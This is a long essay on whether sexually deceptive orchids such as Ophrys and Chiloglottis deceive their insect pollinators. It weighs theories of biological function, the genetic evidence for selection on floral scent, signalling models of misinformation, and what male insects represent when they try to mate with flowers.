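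Robert Cummins set out the main rival theory, which leaves out history, in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He argued that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the system it belongs to. To find the function of a scent, a botanist would pick a capacity of the plant, such as setting seed, and work out what the scent contributes to it. Physiologists often work this way, and they can find out what a valve does without knowing how it evolved.

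Both theories imply that the scent of *Ophrys sphegodes* has the function of attracting male bees, but they differ on chance resemblances. In a garden flower whose ancestors never fooled an insect, a mutation might produce a dark, furry patch on one petal that happens to look like a bee. If a male bee lands on the patch, tries to mate and carries pollen to another plant, the patch already has a function on Cummins's theory, because it has contributed to the plant's reproduction. On the selected-effect theory it has none, because no earlier plant had the patch. If the plant's descendants inherit the patch and spread because males keep landing on it, attracting males will become its function gradually, not at any particular generation.

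The selected-effect theory is more useful for defining deception. On Cummins's theory, any resemblance that happened to help a plant could count as deceptive, so calling a flower deceptive would not explain why it resembles a bee. The patch on the garden flower looks like a bee by chance, but a flower that evolved to mislead resembles a bee because earlier males mistook its ancestors for females. Those mistakes explain why the proportions of so many compounds match the female's, and why the match persists when random mutation would tend to spoil it.

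On the functional account, two physically identical flowers could mislead the same bee in the same way, yet only one would deceive him if only one had been selected for misleading bees. This is odd, since the flower's history seems irrelevant to what is happening to the bee. People already make a similar distinction between speakers. Someone who directs a traveller to the wrong platform by honest mistake misleads him as thoroughly as a liar would, yet most people would not call it deception. On the functional account, a history of selection distinguishes the deceptive flower as purpose distinguishes the liar.

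### Evidence that males have selected the scent

If a trait's function depends on its history, a close match between flower and female insect is not enough to show that the flower's function is to mislead males. Biologists also need evidence that the match exists because of its effect on them. *Ophrys* is a good genus for finding this evidence because, as Paulus points out, each species attracts its own pollinator, so it is clear which insects would have done the selecting.

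The best evidence concerns the alkenes. A plant makes an alkene from a fatty acid, a chain of carbon atoms with an acid group at one end. An enzyme called a desaturase puts a double bond into the chain. Other enzymes then lengthen the chain at the acid end, so the double bond stays the same distance from the other end. The resulting alkene therefore depends on where the desaturase acts, and males are sensitive to the difference.

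Xu, Schlüter and colleagues (2012), in *The Genetic Basis of Pollinator Adaptation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid*, studied the desaturase genes of *Ophrys sphegodes*, *Ophrys garganica* and *Ophrys exaltata*, close relatives that flower together in southern Italy but attract different bees. *O. sphegodes* and *O. garganica* produce many alkenes with the double bond at the ninth or twelfth carbon, and plants with more of these alkenes had more active copies of two genes, *SAD1* and *SAD2*. In *O. exaltata*, the quantity of alkenes with the double bond at the seventh carbon rose with the activity of a different gene, *SAD5*.

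The researchers then tested what happens when a flower has the wrong alkenes. They watched stems of *O. exaltata* for ten minutes among males of its pollinator, added the alkenes typical of *O. sphegodes*, and watched for ten more minutes. Approaches and contacts both fell by about 40%. For the reverse test, they gave the pollinator of *O. sphegodes* a choice between plastic beads with that orchid's scent and beads with the same scent plus *O. exaltata*'s alkenes. The added alkenes reduced approaches by about 30% and contacts by about 60%.

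The bead test is more convincing than the test with real flowers, in which the altered scent always came second, on the same stem and in the same place. Males lose interest in flowers they have already tried, so learning may account for part of the 40%. Xu and colleagues also counted visits, not seeds, but fewer visits probably mean fewer offspring in a plant that depends on them to reproduce.

The genes also contain evidence of selection. If mutations that change a gene's protein have accumulated unusually fast compared with those that don't, selection has probably favoured changes to the protein. Xu and colleagues found that this happened in *SAD1* and *SAD2* after the two genes separated. In *O. exaltata*, where the alkenes these genes help produce put the pollinator off, most plants barely use *SAD2*. The few that do use it have versions that are broken or probably less effective.

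The evidence for the genes behind the seventh-carbon alkenes is weaker. In *O. sphegodes* and *O. garganica*, a close relative of *SAD5* called *SAD6* has mutations that disable it. Selection against the wrong alkenes could have caused this, but genes also decay when they are unused. Xu and colleagues found no sign of positive selection in the *SAD5* and *SAD6* sequences, and they think selection acted mainly on how active the genes are. They had not yet confirmed in the laboratory that the *SAD5* enzyme puts the double bond where they expect.

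A complete genome of *Ophrys sphegodes* has since supported part of this account. Russo, Alessandrini and colleagues (2024), in *Genome of the early spider-orchid Ophrys sphegodes provides insights into sexual deception*, found *SAD1* and *SAD2* in a cluster of four similar genes on one chromosome. They also found four full-length copies of genes like *SAD5*, none of which appears to work. This is expected in a species whose pollinator avoids the alkenes associated with *SAD5*.

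Russo and colleagues also compared 126 plants from *O. sphegodes* and three relatives that grow alongside it, looking for stretches of the genome where the species differ most. The clearest was a region of about 20 million DNA letters on chromosome 2, which contains none of the genes they had listed in advance as likely to make hydrocarbons or pigments. They suspect it contains genes that regulate others, but nobody has connected it to the scent. So although the evidence for selection on particular alkenes is good, it does not show that the alkenes account for most of the evolution that separates these species.

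Other botanists doubt that selection by pollinators explains as much of the variety in *Ophrys* as people suppose. *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species* reports measurements of 51 features in 457 plants. Within each of the genus's nine main groups, the plants blended into one another. According to the paper, it is unclear how much of this variation is genetic, and how much of the genetic part is adaptation. But the measurements did not include scent, so these doubts apply more to the shapes and colours of the flowers than to the alkenes.

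### How *Chiloglottis* makes its attractant

*Chiloglottis* orchids also make their attractant, chiloglottone, by way of fatty acids, but it is a much stranger compound than an alkene. Chemists think the flower joins two short fragments from the pathways that build and break down fatty acids. Wong, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for the Involvement of Fatty Acid Biosynthesis and Degradation*, tested this with cerulenin, a drug that blocks an enzyme needed to build fatty acid chains. They stood flowers that had run out of chiloglottone in the drug for three days, then exposed them to two hours of ultraviolet light, which the flowers need to make more. The treated flowers made 64% less chiloglottone than untreated ones in *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* and 88% less in *Chiloglottis valida*.

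The experiment shows which pathway the flower depends on, but not that males selected for what the pathway produces. Because the drug blocks fatty acid production in general, the experiment also cannot identify the particular genes responsible. The timing and location of production are more suggestive. Wong and colleagues found that many genes in these pathways are more active in the raised lump that males seize than in the rest of the labellum, and become more active as the bud matures. It is not obvious why a mere by-product of the plant's metabolism would appear there just as the flower is about to open.

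### When the scent changes, the pollinator can change

If the scent's function is to mislead one particular insect, a change of scent should often mean a change of insect. *Ophrys sphegodes* and *Ophrys exaltata* fit this, as do several Australian orchids. *Chiloglottis valida* uses one chiloglottone, while a nearly identical orchid, not yet formally named, uses that compound and a second one. *Three Chemically Distinct Floral Ecotypes in Drakaea livida* describes more generally how *Chiloglottis* species that grow together use different combinations from a shared pool of similar compounds.

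A small change in scent may be enough to begin a switch of pollinators. *Floral scent and species divergence in a pair of sexually deceptive orchids*, a study of *Ophrys insectifera* and its relatives, found that a few compounds can prompt at least occasional mating attempts by a new pollinator. Occasional attempts are enough for selection to start acting on, as long as some of them move pollen.

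*Chiloglottis trapeziformis* and *Chiloglottis valida* look like a counterexample because they use the same chiloglottone but attract different wasps, *Neozeleboria cryptoides* and *Neozeleboria monticola* respectively. The two orchids mostly grow in different places, so each may attract whichever local wasp uses the compound. If so, a change of place, like a change of scent, can change the pollinator. The same molecule would then have the function of misleading a different wasp in each orchid, because different males selected for it.

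### Old compounds with a new function

The ancestors of *Ophrys* were probably making alkenes long before any of this selection took place. Schiestl and Cozzolino found alkenes in nearly all the related orchids they examined, and inferred from the family tree that the common ancestor made them too. They call this a preadaptation, a trait that evolved earlier and later became useful for something else.

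Even if alkenes first evolved as part of a waterproof coating, fooling bees can still be their function rather than a lucky extra. The selected-effect theory, at least in the form used here, bases a trait's function on why it persists, not on how it originated. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, but the long, stiff feathers of a bird's wing are for flying, since flight explains why birds still have them and why they have that shape.

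Alkenes could have acquired their new function as follows. At first, a plant's wax contained a few alkenes that the females of some bee species also carried. A male occasionally landed on a flower because of them and moved some pollen. That was an accident, like the patch on the garden flower. But plants differed genetically in their alkenes, and those whose labellum smelled slightly more like the female attracted more males and left more offspring. Over many generations, the proportions of alkenes on the labellum moved towards whatever attracted the most males. By then, the labellum had those proportions partly because they misled males, so misleading males had become the alkenes' function.

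The new function belongs to the blend on the labellum, not to the presence of wax. The leaves have much the same wax, and nothing suggests that its function there is to attract bees. The labellum's wax may also keep it from drying out. Artiga and Paternotte allow a trait to have two functions, and give the example of mimicry that both hides an animal from its prey and protects it from predators.

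Gene duplication helps explain how a plant can change its scent without damaging the rest of its chemistry. Every plant needs desaturases for ordinary purposes, so a mutation in its only copy of a desaturase gene could be harmful. If the gene is duplicated, one copy can keep its original function while the other changes. *Ophrys* still has a desaturase gene, *SAD3*, that is probably active throughout the plant and plays no direct part in making alkenes, according to *Modeling the two-locus architecture of divergent pollinator adaptation*. The genes involved in scent have multiplied. *O. sphegodes* has several genes of the *SAD2* type and several of the *SAD5* type, while Russo and colleagues found one of each in *Platanthera*, the closest relative with a sequenced genome.

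Gene duplication gives selection more genes to act on, but it does not show which effects selection favoured. Another family of fatty acid enzymes has grown in *Ophrys*, with 15 genes that all group with a single *Platanthera* gene. These enzymes may help to make the scent, but the family also has a role in plant defence, so selection may have kept the extra copies for reasons unrelated to bees.

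The function of misleading bees is also fairly recent in the history of the genus. Russo and colleagues put the age of *Ophrys* at about 4.9 million years and report that its earliest branch probably attracted wasps. Two other branches later switched independently to *Andrena* bees. Fooling *Andrena nigroaenea* in particular must be more recent still.

The function of the whole flower may have changed in a similar way. Studies of orchid family trees suggest that sexual deception sometimes evolved in plants whose flowers had imitated food flowers or sheltered insects. It is hard to imagine all the necessary changes happening at once, so biologists look for intermediate forms that could have worked. *Caladenia robinsonii*, the spider orchid that wasps pollinate while trying to feed, may resemble one. *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour* reports sugar on the surface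 of its labellum. A plant that already fed wasps could have evolved the sexual scent first, with mating attempts shifting to the labellum later.

In *The evolution of floral deception in Epipactis veratrifolia (Orchidaceae)*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2014) propose a comparable change in an orchid that imitates aphids. Hoverflies whose larvae eat aphids lay eggs on its flowers and pollinate them. As the paper's title indicates, they think the relationship moved from defence to pollination, presumably because hoverflies that came for real aphids helped protect the plant. Neither orchid is an ancestor of the fully deceptive ones, and each shows only that such an intermediate can survive.

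### A bee orchid that does without bees

The flower of the bee orchid, *Ophrys apifera*, may have lost the function of misleading insects. It has the furry, patterned labellum typical of the genus, and in parts of the Mediterranean male bees still try to mate with it. But in much of its range, especially in the north, the orchid pollinates itself. Darwin described how this happens in his book on orchids. The pollinia have unusually long, thin stalks. They drop out of their pouches and dangle in front of the stigma, and a light wind is enough to swing them onto it.

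Self-pollination is common in plants and guarantees seeds where pollinators are scarce. *Epipactis bucegensis*, an article about another self-pollinating orchid, cites an estimate that 10 to 15% of flowering plants pollinate themselves, and lists *Ophrys* among the orchid genera in which this occurs. The bee orchid is a useful test because it pollinates itself but has kept its disguise.

The claim that such a flower "no longer fools anyone" can mean two things. It can mean that the flower has had no visitors this year, or for several years. That alone doesn't remove the function, just as sperm don't lose theirs by failing to reach an egg. It can also mean that fooling males has stopped affecting which plants leave descendants. In that case the flower still looks like a bee because its ancestors fooled bees, but selection hasn't favoured the resemblance for a long time.

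Whether a flower of the second kind still has the function of misleading males depends on how far back the relevant history goes. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) that functions depend on recent selection, which explains why a trait has been maintained. This fits the definition used here, on which a function has to explain why the trait is still there. If any past selection counted, the labellum would always be for misleading males, but by the same reasoning the eyes of a blind cave fish would still be for seeing. If only recent selection counts, the flowers of a bee orchid population that has pollinated itself for long enough still resemble bees but no longer have the function of misleading them. Mediterranean flowers that still get pollen from deceived males would keep the function, although they belong to the same species and look the same.

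It is harder to know which populations have reached that point. Plants that can pollinate themselves should gradually put fewer resources into attracting insects. *Evolution of floral scent in relation to self-incompatibility* (Petrén, Toräng and colleagues, 2021) reports that many self-pollinating plants have less showy flowers, but researchers have paid less attention to scent. A well-preserved labellum might therefore suggest that pollination by males still matters, perhaps because an occasional cross between plants produces fitter seedlings. It might also mean that too little time has passed for it to change, or that the flower takes so few resources to make that selection hardly acts against it.

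Another self-pollinating orchid, *Epipactis albensis*, shows why the persistence of a lure is weak evidence that it still has a function. The plant doesn't need insects, and when Jakubska-Busse, Czeluśniak and colleagues (2022) watched it for five years, in *Why does an obligate autogamous orchid produce insect attractants in nectar?*, they saw only accidental visitors such as ants and aphids. It still makes nectar containing compounds that could attract insects. For the bee orchid, genetic tests on northern seeds could show how many were fathered by another plant, and whether those seedlings do better. If hardly any were, the lure has probably lost its function in the north, even if it still occasionally fools a stray male.

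### Is the function just to move pollen?

A more general objection applies even to orchids that deceive bees every spring. Natural selection favours traits that help a plant leave offspring. A plant benefits when its pollen reaches another flower, and what happens inside the male insect matters only insofar as it affects that. Selection would have favoured the scent just as strongly if it had moved as much pollen without causing any error. So the scent's function is to get pollen transferred, and the male's error is a side effect.

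The ancestors of today's orchids succeeded both by misleading males and by moving pollen, and the two went together, so their success does not help show that the flower is for misleading males. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this kind of difficulty for selected-effect theories in general. When two effects of a trait have always occurred together, the fact that the trait was selected does not by itself seem to settle which effect it was selected for.

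But the flower moves its pollen by misleading the male, so these are not rival descriptions of a single event. The scent puts the male into a certain state, he tries to mate, the pollinia stick to him, and he carries them to another flower. In *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995), Neander imagines a similar sequence in antelopes, where a mutation alters the haemoglobin, the blood then takes up more oxygen, and the animals can therefore live on higher ground. Selection favoured the mutation for all of these effects, each leading to the next, and it would be arbitrary to count only the last.

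The objection also proves too much. If a trait's only function were its last effect, transferring pollen would not be a function either, because it is a means to producing seeds, which are a means to having descendants. Pumping blood would not be the function of the heart, and every trait of every organism would have the single function of leaving descendants. Biologists talk about functions to say what each part does towards that end. The scent and the glue on the pollinia both help to transfer pollen, but they do it in different ways, and "transferring pollen" leaves out the difference.

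It also leaves out the difference between an orchid and an honest flower. A flower with nectar may also use its scent to get its pollen moved, by attracting bees to food that is really there. Distinguishing the two requires mentioning what the scent leads the insect to expect, or at least to do, and whether the flower provides it.

In *Caladenia robinsonii*, attracting the wasp and getting him to move the pollen are separate steps that depend on different parts of the flower. The scent from the sepal tips brings him to the flower under a false impression, if wasps have impressions. *Sexual attraction with pollination during feeding behaviour* reports an experiment in which researchers cut off these tips and pinned them under the labellum, and a similar proportion of wasps still tried to feed. If we said that the function of every part was to move pollen, we would miss this difference between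 the parts.

The orchid seems to benefit from the absence of a real female. This matters because a critic could accept the argument so far and still object to the word "misleading", on the grounds that the function is to attract males and make them try to mate, whether or not a female is there. In the insect family that pollinates *Chiloglottis* and *Caladenia*, the male carries the female to a source of food while they mate. If he found a female on the flower, he would leave with her instead of looking for another. The orchid needs him to respond as he would to a female and then keep searching, so it helps that his response is a mistake. This argument is weaker for bees whose males do not carry the female away, although these males also have to move on to another plant.

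The reply therefore shows that pollen transfer does not exclude misleading as a function, and that naming only the transfer leaves out what the scent contributes. It cannot show that the male is in a state that could be false. If the scent merely sets off a sequence of movements, as a tap below the knee makes the leg kick, its function is to set off those movements, and nothing in the male is mistaken.

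## Whether the scent is a signal, and what the insect gets wrong

Several philosophers have defined deception roughly as the sending of misleading signals. Their definitions apply to orchids only if the scent is a signal. If the scent worked like a sentence, it could be false, and we could establish that without knowing what goes on inside the wasp. In the same way, a liar's claim that a rusted car is in good condition is false even if the buyer doesn't believe it.

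### Signals and cues

Mosquitoes find people partly by following the carbon dioxide in their breath. Mosquitoes get information from the gas, but people did not evolve to breathe it out for its effect on mosquitoes, so biologists call it a cue. A female wasp's sex pheromone is a signal, because females evolved to release it for its effect on males.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper added a condition about the receiver in *Animal Signals* (2003). They define a signal as something that changes the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has evolved too. The pheromone meets this definition. Males that flew towards it found mates and left offspring, so the response evolved along with the scent.

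The orchid's scent changes what males do, and the evidence from *Ophrys* suggests that it evolved for that reason. Whether it also meets the condition about the receiver depends on how strictly one reads that condition. The scent works only because the male's response evolved, but that response evolved because of females, and males don't leave more offspring by courting orchids. If the response must have evolved to deal with orchids in particular, the scent is not a signal. It isn't a cue either, since it evolved to affect the male.

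Artiga and Paternotte hold that *Ophrys* flowers imitate female bees without signalling. They argue that calling this signalling requires a definition so broad that it covers almost anything and blurs signals with cues. Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, gives a common definition that supports their view, by which signals evolved to carry information about the sender or the environment. The orchid's scent evolved to bring males to the flower, and accurate information about the flower would have kept them away.

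Artiga and Paternotte's other example is the stick insect, which they think sends no more of a signal than a branch does. The orchid is a harder case because it needs the male to come and act, whereas a stick insect benefits when a bird does nothing. The orchid also reaches the male through the same chemical channel that females use, so someone could agree about stick insects and still call the orchid's scent a signal.

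The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis would keep both within the theory of signals. Artiga and Paternotte report that *Animal deception and the content of signals* (Fallis and Lewis 2021) treats even twigs as "degenerate senders", whose interests stay the same whatever the receiver does. A twig gains nothing when a bird ignores it, but the bird still responds to how it looks, and the stick insect exploits that response. The twig is a limiting case of a sender, as a point is of a circle. The theory fits orchids more easily because their model, the female insect, does send a signal, and the flower only has to count as another sender of it.

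Krstić (2023) argues in *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception* that deception cannot be a kind of signalling, because some deceivers send no signal at all. He thinks both his own earlier analysis of deception as manipulation and the functional account can handle these cases. Since there is still no satisfactory definition of manipulation, he concludes that the functional account is the best theory available.

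Krstić's argument is convincing for a general definition, because whether a stick insect deceives a bird should not depend on whether standing still counts as sending a signal. But the signal-based theories can still be useful for orchids. Their calculations only require that the male can smell something that accompanies some situations more often than others, and both cues and signals do this. These theories may also explain misleading without relying on what the male represents, which would avoid the hardest question about him.

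### How the scent changes the odds

The theories use a model that the philosopher David Lewis (not Fallis's co-author) published in 1969. Lewis began with simple examples such as Paul Revere's lantern code, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sender sees whether the British troops are coming by land or by water, and hangs one lantern for land or two for water. The receiver cannot see the troops, so he chooses what to do based on the lanterns. The lanterns mean nothing by themselves. The code works because the sender's rule for hanging them fits the receiver's rule for acting on them.

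Lewis concentrated on cases where both sides want the same outcome. Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), extended the model to senders and receivers with conflicting interests, and to organisms as simple as bacteria. He therefore needed a definition of misinformation that did not refer to beliefs. Fallis and Lewis quote his definition in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. A signal carries information about a state of the world if receiving it changes that state's probability. It carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Skyrms calls it deception if the sender sends misinformation systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

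To apply the definition to an orchid, suppose that at any moment of a male's search flight there is a 5% chance that a female is near, a 10% chance that an orchid is near, and an 85% chance that neither is. Females and orchids give off the same scent, and nothing else does. The male will then smell it 15% of the time. A female will be the source on a third of those occasions and an orchid on two thirds.

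| What is near the male (invented figures) | Probability before the scent | Probability after the scent |
|---|---|---|
| A female | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| An orchid | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 0.85 | 0 |

Selection or learning can adjust the male's behaviour to how often the scent accompanies each situation, so he does not have to calculate these figures.

If an orchid is nearby, the scent raises the probability of the truth from 0.10 to 0.67, but it also raises the probability of a falsehood, that a female is near, from 0.05 to 0.33. On Skyrms's definition, raising the probability of a falsehood is enough for misinformation. It is also deception, because the orchid gets its pollen moved and the male does worse than if he had known about the orchid and flown on.

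Following the scent can still be the male's best policy. Suppose a mating benefits him by *b*, a wasted visit harms him by *c*, and flying on does neither. With two orchids for every female, each approach has an average net benefit of *b*/3 − 2*c*/3, which is positive if *b* is more than twice *c*. With ten orchids for every female, *b* would have to be more than ten times *c*. A male that ignored the scent would avoid wasting time on orchids but miss every female he could have found by it.

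### Why critics reject this definition

By Skyrms's definition, even a real female's pheromone carries misinformation, because it raises the probability that an orchid is nearby from 0.10 to 0.67 when there is none. This isn't deception, since the male loses nothing by following the scent, but it is strange to call the scent misleading.

The same thing happens with any signal that rules out one possibility and leaves several open. The remaining possibilities become more probable, though only one of them is true. Fallis and Lewis compare this to a game in which a ball is under one of three cups. If you turn over one cup and find nothing, the probability for each of the other two rises from a third to a half, though one of them is empty. You have still learned something true about where the ball is, and nobody has misled you.

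This becomes a serious problem when an incomplete signal also benefits the sender. In a game that Fallis and Lewis invented, the females of an imaginary species live on land, in water or in both. Land-dwelling and amphibious females send one signal, and aquatic females send another. A male that gets the shared signal does best to mate on the beach. With an amphibious female, this gets him 8 points instead of the 10 he would have got in the water, while she gets 10 instead of 2. By Skyrms's definition, she has deceived him. But all he has learned from the signal is that she isn't aquatic, which is true. She has withheld information, which most people would distinguish from deceiving.

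Fallis and Lewis also think Skyrms is wrong to measure the sender's benefit against what it would have got if the receiver had known the truth. In another of their games, a sender gets 4 points from a misleading signal and nothing if the receiver knows the truth, so it benefits by this measure. But it would have got 12 from a signal that carried no information, so selection would tend to eliminate the misleading one. If such a signal appears anyway, it may be an accident. The orchid benefits by both comparisons, since it would get no visits from males that knew it was a flower or from males that couldn't smell it. A selected-effect theory of function deals with the problem by requiring that the benefit explain why the trait is still there.

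Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities as a whole less accurate. One measure of accuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors, so a lower score is better. In the invented example with an orchid nearby, the score falls from about 1.5 before the scent to about 0.2 after it. On this measure, the scent leaves the male much better informed, so the orchid has not misled him.

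Fallis and Lewis accepted the equivalent conclusion about *Photuris* fireflies, whose females imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. Once the imitation is well established, a flash raises the probability of both kinds of female by the same factor, so they concluded that the imitation is sneaky but not deceptive.

They did think the flash misled males when the imitation was new, and the orchid figures show how this could happen. Suppose only one orchid in a hundred has evolved the scent. A male that smells it then has a 98% chance of finding a female, and the chance that an orchid is nearby drops from 10% to 2%. If the source is in fact one of the rare scented orchids, the scent has made the truth less probable. As the scent spreads through the orchid population, this effect weakens and then reverses.

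*Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether a false signal is still deceptive once receivers have allowed for it. If not, the orchid would deceive males only until its deception became common.

The trouble with Fallis and Lewis's result is that it concerns the average encounter. A male at a flower tries to mate with it, rather than doing something two thirds suited to an orchid and one third suited to a female.

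### If the scent means "female or orchid"

The question of what the scent means raises a similar problem. Both females and orchids produce it, so perhaps it means "female or orchid". Philosophers call this disjunctive content, after the logical term for statements of the form "A or B". If the scent means this, it is never false, because a female or an orchid is always nearby. By the same reasoning, any mimic's signal would be true, since it would mean "model or mimic".

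In their 2021 paper, Fallis and Lewis accept that mimicry teaches the receiver this kind of truth. But they now call mimicry a prototypical example of animal deception and offer a new account of content to explain how it misleads. Other philosophers have also looked for a reason to say that the scent means only "female".

Jonathan Birch proposed in 2014 that a signal's content depends on the information it would carry in a similar situation where each state had its own signal. If orchids and females smelled different, males would follow the females' scent and ignore the orchids'. The females' scent would then mean "female", so on Birch's proposal it means "female" now, and it is false when it comes from an orchid.

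An orchid with its own scent would attract no males and would gain by copying the female, so an arrangement in which orchids and females have different scents would not be stable. As Artiga and Paternotte summarise Birch's view, one can look instead at the closest game in which such an arrangement would be stable. Alternatively, orchids could keep the present scent and females could adopt a new one. That situation seems more distant, since males would have to change their response too, but Birch's answer requires some way of deciding which situation is nearest.

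Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett proposed in 2019 to determine a signal's meaning by looking only at the part of the game where the players have common interests. A male and a receptive female both gain if he finds her, while he gains nothing from finding an orchid. On this proposal, the scent gets its meaning from its use by females.

Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao tie a signal's content to the consequences that keep the signalling going. Males still respond to the scent because it leads some of them to females. Their visits to orchids help explain why orchids still produce the scent, but don't help maintain the males' response, which the orchids depend on. On this approach too, the scent is most naturally read as meaning "female".

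Artiga and Paternotte look for the falsehood in the male's inner state, so they do not need the scent to mean anything. One of their reasons is that a true signal can deceive. Suppose I know that you distrust me, and I tell you truthfully that a road is dangerous so that you will think it safe. You then form a false belief from my true statement.

They suggest using a theory that bases content on function to say what the male's state is about. In a simple version, a state means that a female is near if the male has a mechanism whose function is to produce that state when a female is near. The reasoning about functions is the same as for the flower. Earlier males left descendants because the mechanism produced the state near females, and producing it near orchids did not help. On this account, deception takes two steps. Males evolve a state that represents females, and orchids evolve to produce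 that state when no female is near.

This also explains why the orchid case differs from that of the monarch and viceroy butterflies. Both butterflies taste bad, so a bird is right to avoid either one, and a state that covers both is useful to it. A male insect's attempt to mate is the right response to a female but useless with a flower, so there is no similar reason to say that his state is also about orchids.

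Theories of this family disagree about how specific the content is. The usual example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Neander argued in *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, so the state is accurate even if the thing is a pellet. Millikan holds that the state represents food, because the frog's response succeeds only if it gets food. Similarly, the state of a male *Neozeleboria cryptoides* responding to the orchid might represent a female, or only a source of chiloglottone. If it represents only a source of chiloglottone, he has made no error, because the orchid is one.

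Artiga and Paternotte say their account is compatible with either Millikan's theory or Neander's. For the orchid, Millikan's is the safer choice. On her theory, what the state represents depends on what the male does with it, and landing, taking up a mating position and probing all succeed only if a female is there. A defender of Neander's approach could answer that each step has its own trigger, such as a scent, a dark shape or the direction of some hairs, and that the flower has all of them. The male would then not be wrong about anything, although the whole sequence would be wasted.

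### What males do after a failed attempt

A male's response to the same flower usually varies, which it shouldn't if he were only responding to triggers in a fixed way. In *Behaviour of sexually deceived ichneumonid wasps and its implications for pollination*, Weinstein, Davis and colleagues (2016) put a flowering *Cryptostylis* stem at each corner of a one-metre square and followed 240 wasps until each one left. Of the wasps that landed, about a third tried to mate with the first flower, but only 11% did with the third. Contact with the column also fell, from about 50% of landing wasps on the first flower to 35% on the second and 17% on the third.

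Weinstein and colleagues think the wasps were learning, though the evidence is limited. Only 18 wasps made a third visit, and two of them tried to mate. Some males may also have run short of sperm, since this species sometimes ejaculates on *Cryptostylis* flowers. The researchers did not have enough flowers to check this. In another wasp of the same family, males typically ignore females for an hour after mating.

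The wasps also did not consistently avoid the flowers they had tried. A third of those that made a second visit went back to the flower they had just left. When the researchers marked wasps and put flowers in the same place again, about a quarter of the wasps returned and touched the column on the same day, and half did so within a week. Seven wasps made half of the week's return visits.

Other species avoid known sites more strictly. According to Weinstein and colleagues, the Australian wasps *Neozeleboria cryptoides* and *Zaspilothynnus trilobatus* did not return to an orchid site on the same day but did after 24 hours. Weinstein (2020) adds in *Pollination ecology of Australian sexually deceptive orchids* that males may learn to avoid dense patches of orchids.

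Weinstein and colleagues doubt that this avoidance is a defence against being fooled, because it lasts only a day and the orchids flower for weeks. They suggest that males evolved to stay away from places where they have recently met a female, since another is unlikely to emerge there soon. Males of the parasitic wasp *Alabagrus texanus* avoid a place for an hour after a female has emerged there. The habit would be useful whether or not the male had mated.

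If they are right, a male that avoids the site is still treating the orchid as a female. His avoidance then supports the view that his state is about females, but it is poor evidence that he notices his mistake. It also fits Paulus's idea that male bees treat a visited flower like a female that has rejected them.

Bees provide better evidence that a failed attempt makes a difference. Stejskal, Streinzer and colleagues (2015), in *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid*, filmed ten males of the bee *Eucera berlandi* at flowers of *Ophrys heldreichii*, which has a bright, intricate pattern on its dark labellum. The males flew to the flower in less than a second and typically tried to mate for about six seconds. They then hovered two to four centimetres in front of it, facing the pattern, typically for about 25 seconds. Earlier work had found that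 males land just as readily on flowers without the pattern, so they inspect it only after trying to mate.

Stejskal and colleagues think the males are memorising the pattern to avoid that plant. The males are scarce and fly for only a few weeks, so the researchers trained 16 honeybees instead, with sugar for choosing one pattern and bitter quinine for choosing another. Eight bees learned to distinguish patterns from different plants, and chose correctly more than 70% of the time. The other eight had to distinguish patterns from the same plant, and still did no better than chance after 140 choices.

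This matches what Paulus found when he offered males flowers from the same plant and from different plants. But the honeybees needed at least 50 choices to learn, and a male *Eucera* usually visits only a few orchids before he loses interest. Stejskal and colleagues argue that males probably learn faster because a mistake is worse for them, which is plausible but untested. Scent may matter more in other species. Stejskal and colleagues report that males of *Andrena nigroaenea* seem to memorise the scent of individual *Ophrys sphegodes* flowers.

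Learning does not by itself prove that the male has represented anything falsely. Many animals respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, and their response often recovers when the stimulus changes. This habituation could explain much of the decline and the renewed interest in a fresh flower, but it explains the hovering less well. A useful experiment would compare males that have just mated with a female to males that have just tried to mate with a flower. If males hover and learn only after the flower, their behaviour depends on whether the attempt succeeded, which would be hard to explain by repetition alone.

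Weinstein and colleagues describe an older laboratory experiment on *Itoplectis conquisitor*, a wasp in the same subfamily as the orchid dupe wasp. Males ignored unscented samples at first, but responded to them after encountering female extracts presented in the same way. One can describe this as simple association, but because the males responded without the scent, an internal state that meant only "source of this scent" would not fit their behavior well.

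### Whether a wasp needs beliefs to be wrong

*Morphological Continua Make Poor Species* describes the male as believing twice that he is with a female. A person who believed this could draw conclusions from it, or abandon the belief on learning that the "female" was a flower. None of the evidence suggests that a wasp or a bee can do the same. If deception requires a false belief of this kind, the orchid probably doesn't deceive the insect.

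Something can be wrong without having beliefs. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong about a half-empty tank because its function is to match the fuel level. Artiga and Paternotte do not require the male to have beliefs, partly because that requirement would rule out the deception of insects and reptiles, which a general account should cover.

How big a concession this is depends on the theory of representation. The simple functional theory requires only a mechanism whose function is to produce a certain state in certain circumstances. Male wasps easily meet that requirement, but a bacterium that swims towards a chemical might meet it too, and perhaps even some reflexes would. A stricter theory might require that the state guide several actions, combine information from several senses, or change with experience. The bees' behaviour gives some evidence that they meet each of these requirements,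 and the wasps' gives rather less.

If the male represents nothing, then on Artiga and Paternotte's account the orchid does not deceive him. It does not mimic a female either, because their definition of mimicry also requires the flower to cause a representational state. They could say, as they do of bacteria, that the case looks like deception because it has features that usually accompany deception, such as a benefit to the sender. But few biologists would stop calling the flower a mimic if they discovered that the wasp's brain represents nothing.

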